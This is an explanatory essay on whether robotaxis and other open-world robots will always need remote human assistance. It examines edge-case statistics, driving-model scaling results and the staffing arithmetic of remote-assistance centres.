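# Will Robots in the Open World Always Need Remote Human Help?

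## What remote assistance is, and what it would mean for it to be permanent

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person at a distance gives a robot at its request, while the robot keeps control of its own motion. Driverless taxis and trucks use it on public roads, and some delivery and household robots also get help from remote people. Engineers disagree about how long this will last. Some think robots in the open world will keep meeting situations they cannot handle, so they will always need remote people. Others expect requests to become so rare that the people cost almost nothing, or expect software to take over their work. Most of the evidence comes from robotaxis, and findings about them do not always apply to robots on pavements or in kitchens.

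### One request from start to finish

A driverless vehicle might request remote assistance when it reaches an unusual road closure. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave this example when US senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a robotaxi reaches a construction site where the cones are laid out oddly. The car's automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive it without a human) detects the cones but cannot determine which lane they close. It sends that question to a support centre, where software passes it to an available remote assistant. Companies use different titles for this job, including agent, tactician, specialist and operator.

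The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras, next to a three-dimensional picture of what the driving system has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the situation. The assistant may only need to confirm, for example, that the left lane is closed. The assistant can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The driving system checks the suggestion against what its sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, and rejoined the road once the way was clear.

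All this takes seconds. The driving system keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo told Markey that in the vast majority of cases the system solves it before the assistant replies. If the assistant's advice does not help either, the car may stay there until a roadside crew drives it away.

Cars from Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, instead stop first, then send the assistant a question and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or draws another path on the screen. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, the car checks the path again before it moves, because a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb in the few seconds the assistant spent drawing.

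### Assistance, driving and monitoring

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) sets out its two main definitions. Remote assistance is information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle when its driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. In remote driving, the remote person does some or all of the driving in real time, by steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear. For other robots, such direct control is usually called teleoperation.

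Remote assistance and remote driving can easily be confused in the control room, so Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing them by where the person's input enters the vehicle's system. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a movement, and then carries out the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. A person whose input enters at the sensing or planning stage is assisting, while one whose input goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. The equipment the person uses makes no difference. Suppose a car's software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and a remote person uses a steering wheel and pedals to "drive" over the shadow on a screen. The person is still assisting if the software uses this input only as evidence that nothing is there and then proceeds on its own plan.

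Six of the seven companies that answered Markey describe their staff as assistants who cannot or do not drive the vehicle. The seventh, Tesla, says it allows remote driving as a last resort, which can begin only at 2 mph or less and may not exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use actual teleoperation in China.

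In continuous remote monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles whether or not they have sent a request. Philip Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes remote staff who act as continuously attentive safety drivers, ready to step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its assistants do not do this, but wait in a common pool and answer the next request from any car. Some arrangements fall in between. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff monitor the fleet but do not get involved in the driving until a vehicle requests help, and Motional tracks every robotaxi in real time from a command centre. Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because a person who monitors needs to know what to look for and what to do about it.

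The difference matters for whether remote assistance will be permanent. A person who must watch ten cars costs a tenth of a wage per car however well the cars drive, while a person who only answers questions costs less per car as the questions get rarer.

Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, thinks the industry relies too heavily on the word "assistance". In Koopman (2025), *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he argues that for current systems any remote activity that involves vehicle motion should probably count as driving, because bad advice can cause a crash. His objection is about responsibility, and he does not dispute the engineering distinction about where the person's input enters the software, which is the distinction that matters for how much human time a fleet uses.

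### Edge cases, the long tail and the safe stop

An edge case is a situation that is missing or rare in a robot's training data. It may look ordinary to a person. A September 2022 Reuters report, reprinted by Carrier Management (2022), gave the example of an unfamiliar set of lane closures, which any commuter would understand at a glance. Lane closures were still a problem in November 2026, when Waymo recalled its robotaxi software over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

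Edge cases also multiply when they combine with other conditions. An executive at the data company Wejo told Reuters that one has to take each edge case and layer variants, such as the weather, on top of it. This produces what statisticians call a long tail or heavy tail, in which each kind of event is rare but there are so many kinds that together they matter. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. No single kind seems to justify a month of an engineer's time. But the car meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average, and a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week meets about 4,000 a week.

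Requests for help do not correspond exactly to edge cases. Waymo's cars send requests even when the driving system could confidently proceed, and some requests only ask whether a passenger has left the car dirty. A robot may also fail to recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation and so never ask for help, which Koopman suggests is how many robotaxi incidents happen. A falling request rate can therefore mean that the software has become more capable or that it asks less readily, and the rate alone does not show which.

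When a vehicle cannot safely continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, describes this as typically pulling off to the side of the road. Aurora says its trucks should do this safely even if no assistant responds. On this account, the assistant helps the trip resume, and immediate safety does not depend on a quick answer.

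The account holds better on slow roads than on fast ones. Alex Harvey, then head of advanced technology at the online grocer Ocado, told Reuters that at 30 mph a vehicle can make an emergency stop and seek help, but that "you can't play that game on a motorway". A small delivery robot on a pavement is an easier case still, although it may block someone's way when it stops. A vehicle that always stops safely can still need a person's help because, as Koopman points out, even an acceptably safe robotaxi will sometimes get stranded mid-journey.

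### Three claims inside the word "permanent"

The Reuters report opened by suggesting that remote supervisors "may be needed permanently". That can mean that at least one person will always be on call for a fleet, that the cost of such people per robot will never shrink towards zero, or that law or public expectation will require them whatever the robots can do. People who argue about permanence often switch between these meanings, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

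Some arithmetic shows how a fleet can always need someone on call while the cost per robot dwindles. The work that a fleet creates for its assistants is the number of robots, times the request rate (how often each one asks), times the handling time (how long one request occupies a person). Imagine 1,000 robots that each send a request once in ten hours of operation, with a handling time of three minutes. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 300 minutes of work, enough to keep five assistants busy. There are 200 robots per assistant. Now let the fleet grow to 100,000 while the request rate falls to once in 1,000 hours. There are still 100 requests an hour and still five busy assistants, but each of them now covers 20,000 robots. The room has never been empty, and the cost per robot has fallen to a hundredth of what it was. (A real fleet would need spare people for busy periods, which changes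 the figures and leaves the logic alone.)

The cost will stay up only if something stops this decline. The request rate might level off well above zero. The handling time might grow if software learns to answer the easy questions and only the hard ones still go to people. Or the operator might have to keep people watching continuously.

Standing oversight is also harder for small fleets, because someone must be on duty whether or not any robot needs help. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes a little over four full-time employees. That is negligible for a fleet of 100,000 taxis, but a business with twenty delivery robots would need roughly one employee for every five robots, even if the robots rarely needed help, unless it shared assistants with other businesses.

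The claim that someone will always be on call could also be false. Software might eventually answer every request that people answer now, and Shi and colleagues mention the possibility of an automated remote operator. Or people might accept that a stuck robot has to wait, which is hard to imagine for a taxi in a traffic lane but easy for a household robot whose owner will be home that evening.

A law can require human operators to be available even if the robots never need their help. Scott (2022) noted in *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says* that California law required a two-way link between an automated vehicle and a human operator. Lawmakers can also vote to repeal such a requirement without any change in the robots.

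### Who holds what

The best-known answer to the question came from Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit. In 2022, Reuters asked him whether he could see a point at which remote overseers should be removed. "Well, my question would be, 'Why?'" he replied. He said he could offer customers peace of mind by having a human there to help, and did not know why he would ever want to get rid of that. Reuters noted that Cruise had never before acknowledged a long-term need for remote operators. Waymo and Argo, a rival backed by Ford and Volkswagen, declined to comment on the question.

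Vogt's answer was about what passengers want, though people have often quoted it as a concession that the machines would never be good enough. It implies that someone will always be on call and is close to the claim about public expectation, but it does not settle the cost.

A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Vogt resigned the following month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and merged Cruise into its work on driver assistance, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. We can't tell from these events whether Vogt was right about remote staff.

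Koosha Kaveh, chief executive of the British remote-driving company Imperium Drive, made the technical claim in the same Reuters report. He expected edge cases to decline as the number of automated cars on the road grew, but said "you will never get to zero edge cases", even decades from now. His company sold remote human help, so he had an interest in the answer. Robert Falck of the Swedish truck maker Einride had gone further in a 2019 IEEE Spectrum column, *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People*. He expected remote drivers to work alongside automated vehicles even at Level 5, the SAE category for a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere a person could. But he wanted one person for every ten vehicles, so he did not think the cost per vehicle had to stay the same.

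Koopman's claim covers a more limited period. He expects robotaxis to need human help for the foreseeable future, meaning this decade and probably the next, barring a major innovation. He thinks companies can still make the business work if remote staff cost less than the drivers they replace.

James Routh, chief executive of the vehicle-testing company AB Dynamics, raised a different doubt with Reuters. He could picture a remote team in charge of self-driving mining trucks on a closed site, but not of vehicles in faster, more open places, where a remote person might react too slowly to danger. His worry applies mainly to designs in which safety depends on the remote person's reactions.

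Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially and will keep falling, and that staffing will change as they do. In its reply to Markey, it gives no date by which it will need no remote staff, and in 2024 it was still promising that a helpful human would be the touch of a button away. Motional expects machine learning to take over part of the work, with software proposing paths for an assistant to approve. It expects to need human help for "at least" the near future, and compares the rarest situations to the last drops of juice in an orange, which are probably not worth squeezing out. When Motional removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas robotaxis in December 2026, it kept employees in the city for passengers to call, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

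The newsletter Understanding AI, in a passage that Human Progress reproduces, most clearly states the view that the cost is already becoming minor. It called Waymo's roughly 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 vehicles "a surprisingly small number", with big implications for the company's commercial prospects. That figure is consistent with everything Koopman has said about the foreseeable future. He and the optimists differ mainly over how far and how fast the need for help will decline, and over what happens when many vehicles call for help at once.

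## How fast unfamiliar situations become rarer as fleets gain experience

If engineers taught the whole fleet to handle each new situation a robot met, new situations would become rarer as the fleet drove more miles. This might happen so quickly that remote assistants soon had little to do, or so slowly that decades of driving made no visible difference. The rate depends on how many kinds of odd situation exist and how rare the rarest ones are, and a fleet's current safety record doesn't show either.

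### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Philip Koopman named the problem in a 2018 position paper, "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling". In his summary of the paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he criticised a simple drive/fail/fix process, in which a company tests a vehicle until something goes wrong, fixes the fault and resumes testing. He wrote that a heavy tail of surprises could keep this process from ever reaching acceptable safety. A vehicle would also need some general ability to cope with novelty and a way to detect surprises.

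A few months later, Koopman (2018) illustrated the idea with two hypothetical cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. Its testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. Its testers also see about a thousand surprises, but almost every one is of a different kind, so they have seen only 1% of the kinds the car could meet. If they fix everything they saw, the car improves from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

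Mileage sets the ceiling in this example. By 100 billion miles, the testers of the unlucky car would have met about 63% of the kinds of situation, and surprises would come once every 2.7 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need about 480 years to get that far, and a fleet a hundred times as large would need about five.

Koopman's 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives further reasons why collecting rare cases may not be enough. Ordinary things can combine into a situation that the car has never trained on. Any good set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but these can appear together in two scenes that look nearly the same and call for different behaviour. If someone rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a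 loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

The world also keeps changing, and much of what a good driver knows is local. Koopman, who lives in Pittsburgh, cites the chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, road closures for foot races, and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic as the light turns green.

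Koopman's last reason is that retraining may not fix a fault even after engineers have found it. This seems to have happened when a school district tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for its buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to turn camera images into a driving plan, is to blame. He thinks this method makes sophisticated behaviour easier to produce and bad behaviour harder to remove, though he calls the idea speculation.

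He proposes testing whether companies can catch enough edge cases, rather than all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk. He says that point is "easily a decade away", if it can be reached at all.

One weakness of Koopman's essay is that it defines any mistake by an automated vehicle as an edge case, unless the equipment is defective. Saying that edge cases will never run out then just means that the cars will never stop making mistakes, which hardly anyone would deny. The disagreement that matters for remote staffing is about the rate, and addressing it requires some mathematics.

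### Estimating the chance that the next event is new

Koopman's two cars start with the same accident rate, but one keeps encountering the same surprises, while the other almost never encounters the same one twice. Statisticians have a method for measuring this difference.

The number is the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

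The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 odd events, which engineers sort into 140 kinds, and 70 of those kinds occurred only once. The chance that the next odd event will be of a new kind is about 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%.

This works because we can remove each event from the log in turn and treat it as the next one to arrive. It would be a surprise only if no other event in the log were of the same kind. The share of one-off events therefore measures how often an event would have been new given the rest of the log. The estimate is practically zero for Koopman's lucky car, which saw every kind about ten times, and about 99% for the unlucky one.

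The same counts can be used to forecast how many new kinds will appear. To measure how heavy the tail is, Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, divide the number of kinds seen only once by the number of all kinds seen. Here the ratio is 70/140, or 0.5. Their formula then predicts about 58 new kinds by the time the log doubles to 20,000 events.

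This forecast depends on the tail being heavy. The Good-Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms for distributions that resemble a power law, but *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) recounts a proof that it fails for geometric ones, in which each kind is rarer than the last by a fixed factor. Under a geometric tail, only a few kinds have occurred exactly once at any given time, so the estimate fluctuates widely. No method can learn the missing mass reliably without some assumption about the tail, so an operator can't do it from its logs alone, however long they are.

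### From the shape of the tail to the speed of learning

In a power law model, the k-th most common kind of odd situation has a probability proportional to 1/k^a, where a is greater than 1. When a is small, the probability falls slowly as k increases, so the distribution has a heavy tail.

If the kth most common kind of event has probability proportional to 1/k^a, with a > 1, then after n events a fleet has probably met every kind whose probability is well above 1/n and few of those well below it. The boundary falls at a rank proportional to n^(1/a). The chance that the next event is new is roughly the total probability of all kinds beyond that rank, which is proportional to 1/n^(1−1/a). *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) proves this result and gives the exact constant.

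When a = 2, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar situation falls as 1/√n, so a fleet needs four times the experience to halve it. When a = 1.2, the chance falls as 1/n^(1/6), so halving it takes 2⁶, or 64, times the experience. If the tail is exponentially thin, as in the geometric case, the chance falls roughly as 1/n, so halving it takes about twice the experience.

| Shape of the tail | Experience needed to halve the chance of a new kind | Experience needed to cut it to a tenth | New kinds a year in a fleet with 100 times the miles | New kinds per mile in that fleet |
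|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times | 46 times as many | 46% as many |
| a = 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 22 times as many | 22% as many |
| a = 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 10 times as many | 10% as many |
| a = 3 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 5 times as many | 5% as many |
| Exponentially thin | About 2 times | About 10 times | About as many | About 1% as many |

The value of *a* determines whether a company must multiply its experience by 100 to reach its target, which it can plan for, or by a million, which it can't. But nobody can observe that value directly on the road. Koopman put a question mark in brackets after the word "distribution" on the slide that introduces the heavy tail. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds that a kind of power law fits driving data well, including rare and dangerous events.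 But that law describes how people and automated cars behave in traffic, not how many different kinds of situation they meet.

### Why a growing fleet can meet more surprises and fewer per mile

The last two columns of the table are for a fleet with 100 times the total mileage and 100 times the annual mileage. For example, a small fleet might drive 10 million miles a year and meet 50 new kinds of situation, or five per million miles. If a is 2, the larger fleet drives a billion miles a year and meets 500 new kinds, or one every two million miles.

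This fleet's engineers have ten times as many new problems to deal with each year, and newspaper readers probably see more odd incidents, but a passenger on a given trip is a tenth as likely to run into a situation that the fleet has never met. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, the engineer Squair (2018) paraphrased Koopman as saying that very rare tail events will all become visible once a company multiplies its vehicles. That is correct, but each vehicle also needs less help than before. The cost of remote staff per robot depends on the rate of new situations per mile, not on the fleet's yearly total.

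If the fleet stops growing, the yearly number of new kinds of situations falls too. When a = 2, that number halves by the time the fleet's total mileage quadruples.

This decline will level off above zero if the world keeps producing new kinds of situation. Suppose 100 appear each year in the cities a fleet serves, each common enough for some car to meet it soon. The fleet will then meet about 100 new kinds a year, however old it gets. But the number per car falls as the fleet grows, because 100,000 cars would meet the same new kinds as 1,000 cars, and all of them can use what one car learns. The number per car stays up only if the fleet grows by moving into places with their own oddities, so the number of cities may matter more than the number of cars.

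Unfamiliar situations could become rarer more slowly for household robots. Each robot works in a single home with its own furniture and habits, and what it learns in one kitchen may not help a robot in another.

### Seeing everything once, and never seeing something

Hauer and co-authors (2019) studied how much driving it takes to encounter every type of scenario by treating it as a coupon collector's problem. An example of that problem is working out how many packets of cereal a child must buy to get every toy in a set, when each packet holds one toy at random.

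With N equally common types, the collector needs on average about N × (ln N + 0.58) events. For the 10,000 kinds of odd situation imagined earlier, with one event every 1,000 miles, that is 98,000 events, or 98 million miles. The fleet would meet half the kinds in its first 7 million miles, but after meeting all but one, it would drive another 10 million on average before meeting the last.

Koopman's lucky car has to drive about 520 million miles to meet all 100 of its kinds of unfamiliar situation, so a billion miles of testing is comfortably enough. The unlucky car has to drive 1.2 trillion miles. Americans together drive that far in about five months, based on the nearly 3 trillion miles a year reported by RAND, the research organisation.

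Some kinds of situations are rarer than others, and the rarest determine how long it takes to see them all. If there are infinitely many kinds, a fleet will never see them all. *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* treats this infinite case, in which the number of kinds seen grows without bound. A low enough rate of new kinds is therefore a better target for a robot in the open world than having seen every kind.

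A safety team must also reason about events it has never seen. If an event happens at a steady rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches 3. So after n miles with no event, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to RAND. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. In his NASA slides, Koopman started from one critical mishap per 100 million miles and advised testing for three to ten times that interval. He arrived at a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

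If a fleet drives 10 million miles without meeting a new kind of situation, the rule implies only that such situations arise less than once every 3.3 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week could still meet more than one a week. The rule also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same throughout, but companies update their software all the time. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025) quotes a December 2025 exchange in which Koopman called RAND's calculation dated and said that people had since explored its limits at length.

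### How the assumptions bend the curve

The power-law result assumes that a single sighting teaches the robot enough, but engineers usually need more examples. If the fleet must meet each kind of event ten times before it can handle it, then with a = 2 the formulas of Gnedin and colleagues imply that the share of events it can't handle is about 3.5 times as high. That share still falls at the same pace, so slower learning only delays the decline.

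Failed learning is more serious. Suppose that retraining never works for some kinds of odd event, and that these make up 5% of all odd events. The robot will need help every time one of them recurs, so the rate can't fall below 5% of its starting level, whatever the shape of the tail. The stubborn faults in Koopman's 2026 essay are therefore a stronger argument for permanent help than the heavy tail.

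The mathematics also assumes that kinds are separate, but engineers can't always tell whether two events belong to the same kind. For example, they could count every odd arrangement of cones as a new kind or count them all as one. If a team sorts its log finely, nearly everything in it will have happened only once, and the Good-Turing estimate will be high. Coarse sorting makes few events count as new, even though the car still gets stuck. Two events should count as the same kind if one fix covers both, which a team can learn only by trying the fix.

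Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe how debugging in simulation can fall short, a problem they call the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing. When engineers debug a system until it passes a set of tests, they remove only the bugs those tests can find, and very slightly different bugs may remain.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that fixing problems one by one will never bring failures close to zero because subsystems can interact in too many combinations. For a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause trouble, it counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. That count is too high because it includes the same six subsystems in every possible order. The number of distinct groups is about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix by hand.

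A better objection, from a commenter on the same essay, is that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". The commenter thinks real failures look more like software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Fixing that mistake will probably help with many similar scenes. Combinations are dangerous mainly when the correct behaviour doesn't follow from the parts, as with the stop sign on a loose pole.

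The assumption least favorable to robots is that nothing they learn carries over to kinds of situations they have never met. If some of it does, robots will need help with new kinds of situations less often than they meet them. Many developers are now counting on such transfer. Tech Brew (2026) quotes an industry source who says that the more flexible reasoning of end-to-end models lets cars work through scenarios they have never seen before. Koopman accepts that large pretrained models may handle more rare situations, but doubts that they will make cars acceptably safe on their own any time soon.

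Cars can also learn from some situations without meeting them on the road. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), simulators and generative world models (networks that produce artificial driving scenes) can supply rare and risky conditions on demand, but they need careful calibration to keep the artificial traffic behaving like real traffic. In 2018 Koopman objected that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". World models weaken that objection because they can produce scenes that no engineer specified. In his 2026 essay, Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations but not to be sufficient, because it too has a statistical basis.

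Finally, the theory treats events as independent draws, which Ben-Hamou and colleagues admit is unrealistic even for the words in a sentence. A fleet can encounter a thousand events in a single snowstorm and learn little more than it would from ten. Mileage therefore overstates a fleet's effective experience, especially if the fleet drives the same streets every day.

### What the scaling laws for driving models measure

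Researchers have measured how driving models improve with more data and computing power. The largest of these studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. Each model predicted eleven seconds of traffic from the preceding five.

The prediction error fell as a power law of the computing power used for training. But a power law plus a constant fitted the data significantly better, which means the curve was flattening towards a minimum error that more computing power might not reduce. The constant may exist because some of what road users do is unpredictable in principle, but the researchers think it more likely reflects their limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

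They also let the models drive for 30 seconds in simulation, on scenes picked for interest and diversity. A run counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures again fell with scale towards a constant. This measure is closer to what a remote assistant would care about, because a car stuck behind some cones would fail, but it lumps all failures together and doesn't show whether the unfamiliar scenes improved as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers caution that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for driving quality, and they note that uninteresting behaviour such as driving straight dominates the training data.

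*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model with built-in reasoning, reports the average distance between the model's planned path and the one a human took. The average was 1.016 metres after training on 100,000 video segments, 0.880 metres after 500,000 and 0.874 metres after 2 million. The fourfold increase from 500,000 to 2 million segments cut the error by less than 1%. The model may have been unable to use the extra data because it was small and the number of training steps stayed fixed.

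A driving model's average error barely reflects how it performs in rare situations. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a public dataset of 4,021 difficult driving segments, of types that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. If a model's error in such scenes were ten times its usual error, they would still contribute only about 0.3% of the average, and halving that error would lower the average by about 0.15%. A model could also improve its average a great deal while learning nothing about rare scenes. The paper introducing the dataset finds that the usual measures often fail to assess driving in these situations, and proposes a new score.

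Other results suggest that developers can select useful experience, whereas the power-law model assumes it arrives at random. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zheng and co-authors trained models on 4 million demonstrations from 23 types of scenario. Performance followed a power law in the amount of data, and extra examples of rare scenarios brought significant gains, more than a random sample did, according to the summary in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided their data into domains, estimated how much each would help, and added data where the expected gain was largest. Their method beat the alternatives with up to 80% less data.

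An operator with a large fleet can do this every night by searching its recordings for the few minutes worth learning from. This selection makes learning from each mile more efficient, but it can't supply a situation that no car has recorded, so it doesn't change the Good-Turing estimate.

There is some encouraging evidence for robots other than cars. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises a large study of robots that learn by imitation, which found that performance improved roughly as a power law as the robots trained in more environments and with more objects. The robots also got better at tasks in settings they had never trained in. This is direct evidence that some lessons carry over, but it doesn't show that enough of them do for a household robot to manage alone.

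### Why a request is not the same as a new situation

Even a perfect forecast of new situations would not predict the request rate, because robots sometimes ask for help needlessly and sometimes fail to ask when they need it. For example, a hypothetical fleet meets 1,000 situations per million miles that it can't handle. It recognises 900 of these and asks for help, but misses the other 100. It also sends 4,000 requests about situations it could have handled, so remote assistants receive 4,900 requests when only 1,000 situations required help.

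Suppose the fleet then learns enough that it meets only 100 situations beyond its ability, and it still recognises nine in ten of them. Assistants get 90 requests about those and the same 4,000 unnecessary ones, a total of 4,090. The request rate has fallen by only 17%, even though the fleet meets a tenth as many situations beyond its ability.

Suppose instead that the fleet learns nothing, and the company raises the level of doubt at which a car asks for help. Unnecessary requests drop from 4,000 to 1,000. But the car now sends only 600 requests about situations it can't handle alone, and the number of these in which it continues without help rises from 100 to 400. The company could still present the change as progress, because total requests fall by two thirds, to 1,600.

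Koopman warns about this pressure. Asking for help too often costs money and delays trips, while asking too seldom can be dangerous, so he considers it counterproductive to judge a fleet by how few requests it sends. Machine learning makes the problem worse because, according to his 2026 essay, it tends to be over-confident when acting on edge cases. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A car with that fault would not ask for help with a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

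Some requests for help have little to do with novelty. A car may send one because it has low confidence about the colour of a traffic light, something it has seen millions of times. An operator may also want a person to confirm certain manoeuvres even when the car is nearly always right. These requests don't follow any law about rare kinds of situation. They become less frequent when sensors improve or when the operator decides to trust the software, which the operator may do long before the fleet has met every rare situation, or long after the car has stopped needing the help.

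## How many assistants a fleet needs, and what they cost

The number of remote assistants a fleet needs depends on how often its robots ask for help and how long each answer takes. Operators can use those two quantities to plan staffing, with mathematics that engineers developed for telephone exchanges. For a large robotaxi fleet, the cost of assistants per mile is already low, and it falls further if the cars ask for help less often. The calculation fails when many robots need help at once, because it assumes that each robot needs help independently of the others.

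### From requests to people on duty

With time measured in hours, fleet size times request rate times handling time also gives the average number of sessions in progress at any moment, A. For example, if 3,000 robots each request help once an hour and each request takes one minute to handle, A = 3,000 × 1 × 1/60 = 50.

Fifty assistants would not be enough. Requests arrive at random, so there might be work for 43 people at one moment and for 58 a few minutes later. Assistants who sit idle during a quiet spell can't save that time for a busy one, so with exactly 50 the queue would grow without limit.

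The size of these swings determines how many spare assistants the centre needs. If robots ask for help independently and someone is always free to answer, the number of simultaneous sessions follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, A, so its standard deviation is √A, or about 7 here. A centre that employs A + √A assistants, or about 57, can cope with an ordinary busy spell.

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the waiting times for such systems while studying telephone traffic. According to his formula for callers who queue, if 57 assistants were on duty, about a quarter of requests would wait, for an average of nine seconds. With 64 assistants (A plus twice √A), only about 4% would wait.

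The table applies the A + √A rule to fleets of other sizes, assuming that every robot works around the clock and that assistants earn $30 an hour.

| Robots | Requests per robot | Average sessions at once | Assistants on duty | Robots per assistant | Wages per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One an hour | 0.3 | 1 | 20 | $1.50 |
| 300 | One an hour | 5 | 7 | 43 | 70 cents |
| 3,000 | One an hour | 50 | 57 | 53 | 57 cents |
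| 30,000 | One an hour | 500 | 522 | 57 | 52 cents |
| 30,000 | One every ten hours | 50 | 57 | 526 | 6 cents |

Once a fleet has a few thousand robots, growth alone saves little more money per robot. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 robots lowers the cost per robot by less than a tenth, because spare staff were already only a small part of the total. But if the request rate also falls to a tenth of its earlier level, as in the last row, the cost per robot falls by nine tenths.

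In the power-law model, a fleet with 100 times the mileage meets new kinds of situation 10% as often per mile if *a* is 2, and 46% as often if *a* is 1.2. If requests for help per mile fell by the same proportion, which they may not, a fleet of 300,000 robots would need about 520 assistants with *a* at 2 and 2,350 with *a* at 1.2. Assistants' wages per robot-hour would drop from 57 cents to 5 cents and 23 cents respectively. So even with a very heavy tail, a company could employ 40 times as many assistants and still spend less than half as much on them per robot.

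This gain could be smaller if the requests that remain take longer to handle. For example, nine requests in ten might be easy and take 30 seconds each, while the tenth is hard and takes five and a half minutes, for an average of one minute. If software learns to answer all the easy ones, the centre receives 90% fewer requests, but the average number of sessions falls only from 50 to 27.5, because the hard requests took up more than half the time. The centre would still need about 33 people.

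The number of assistants needed also varies with the time of day. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) estimates from New York taxi records that about 6.1% of a day's miles fall in the busiest hour, nearly one and a half times the hourly average. A centre that kept its peak staff on all day would pay for many idle hours. Waymo said in its reply to Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

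Human stamina is another limit. In the table, the 57 assistants are busy 88% of the time and the 522 are busy 96% of the time, which few people could keep up for a whole shift. Capping their busy time at 80% would require 63 assistants for the fleet of 3,000 and 625 for the fleet of 30,000. Both fleets would then have 48 robots per assistant, so the larger one would lose its advantage.

### The cost per mile and per trip

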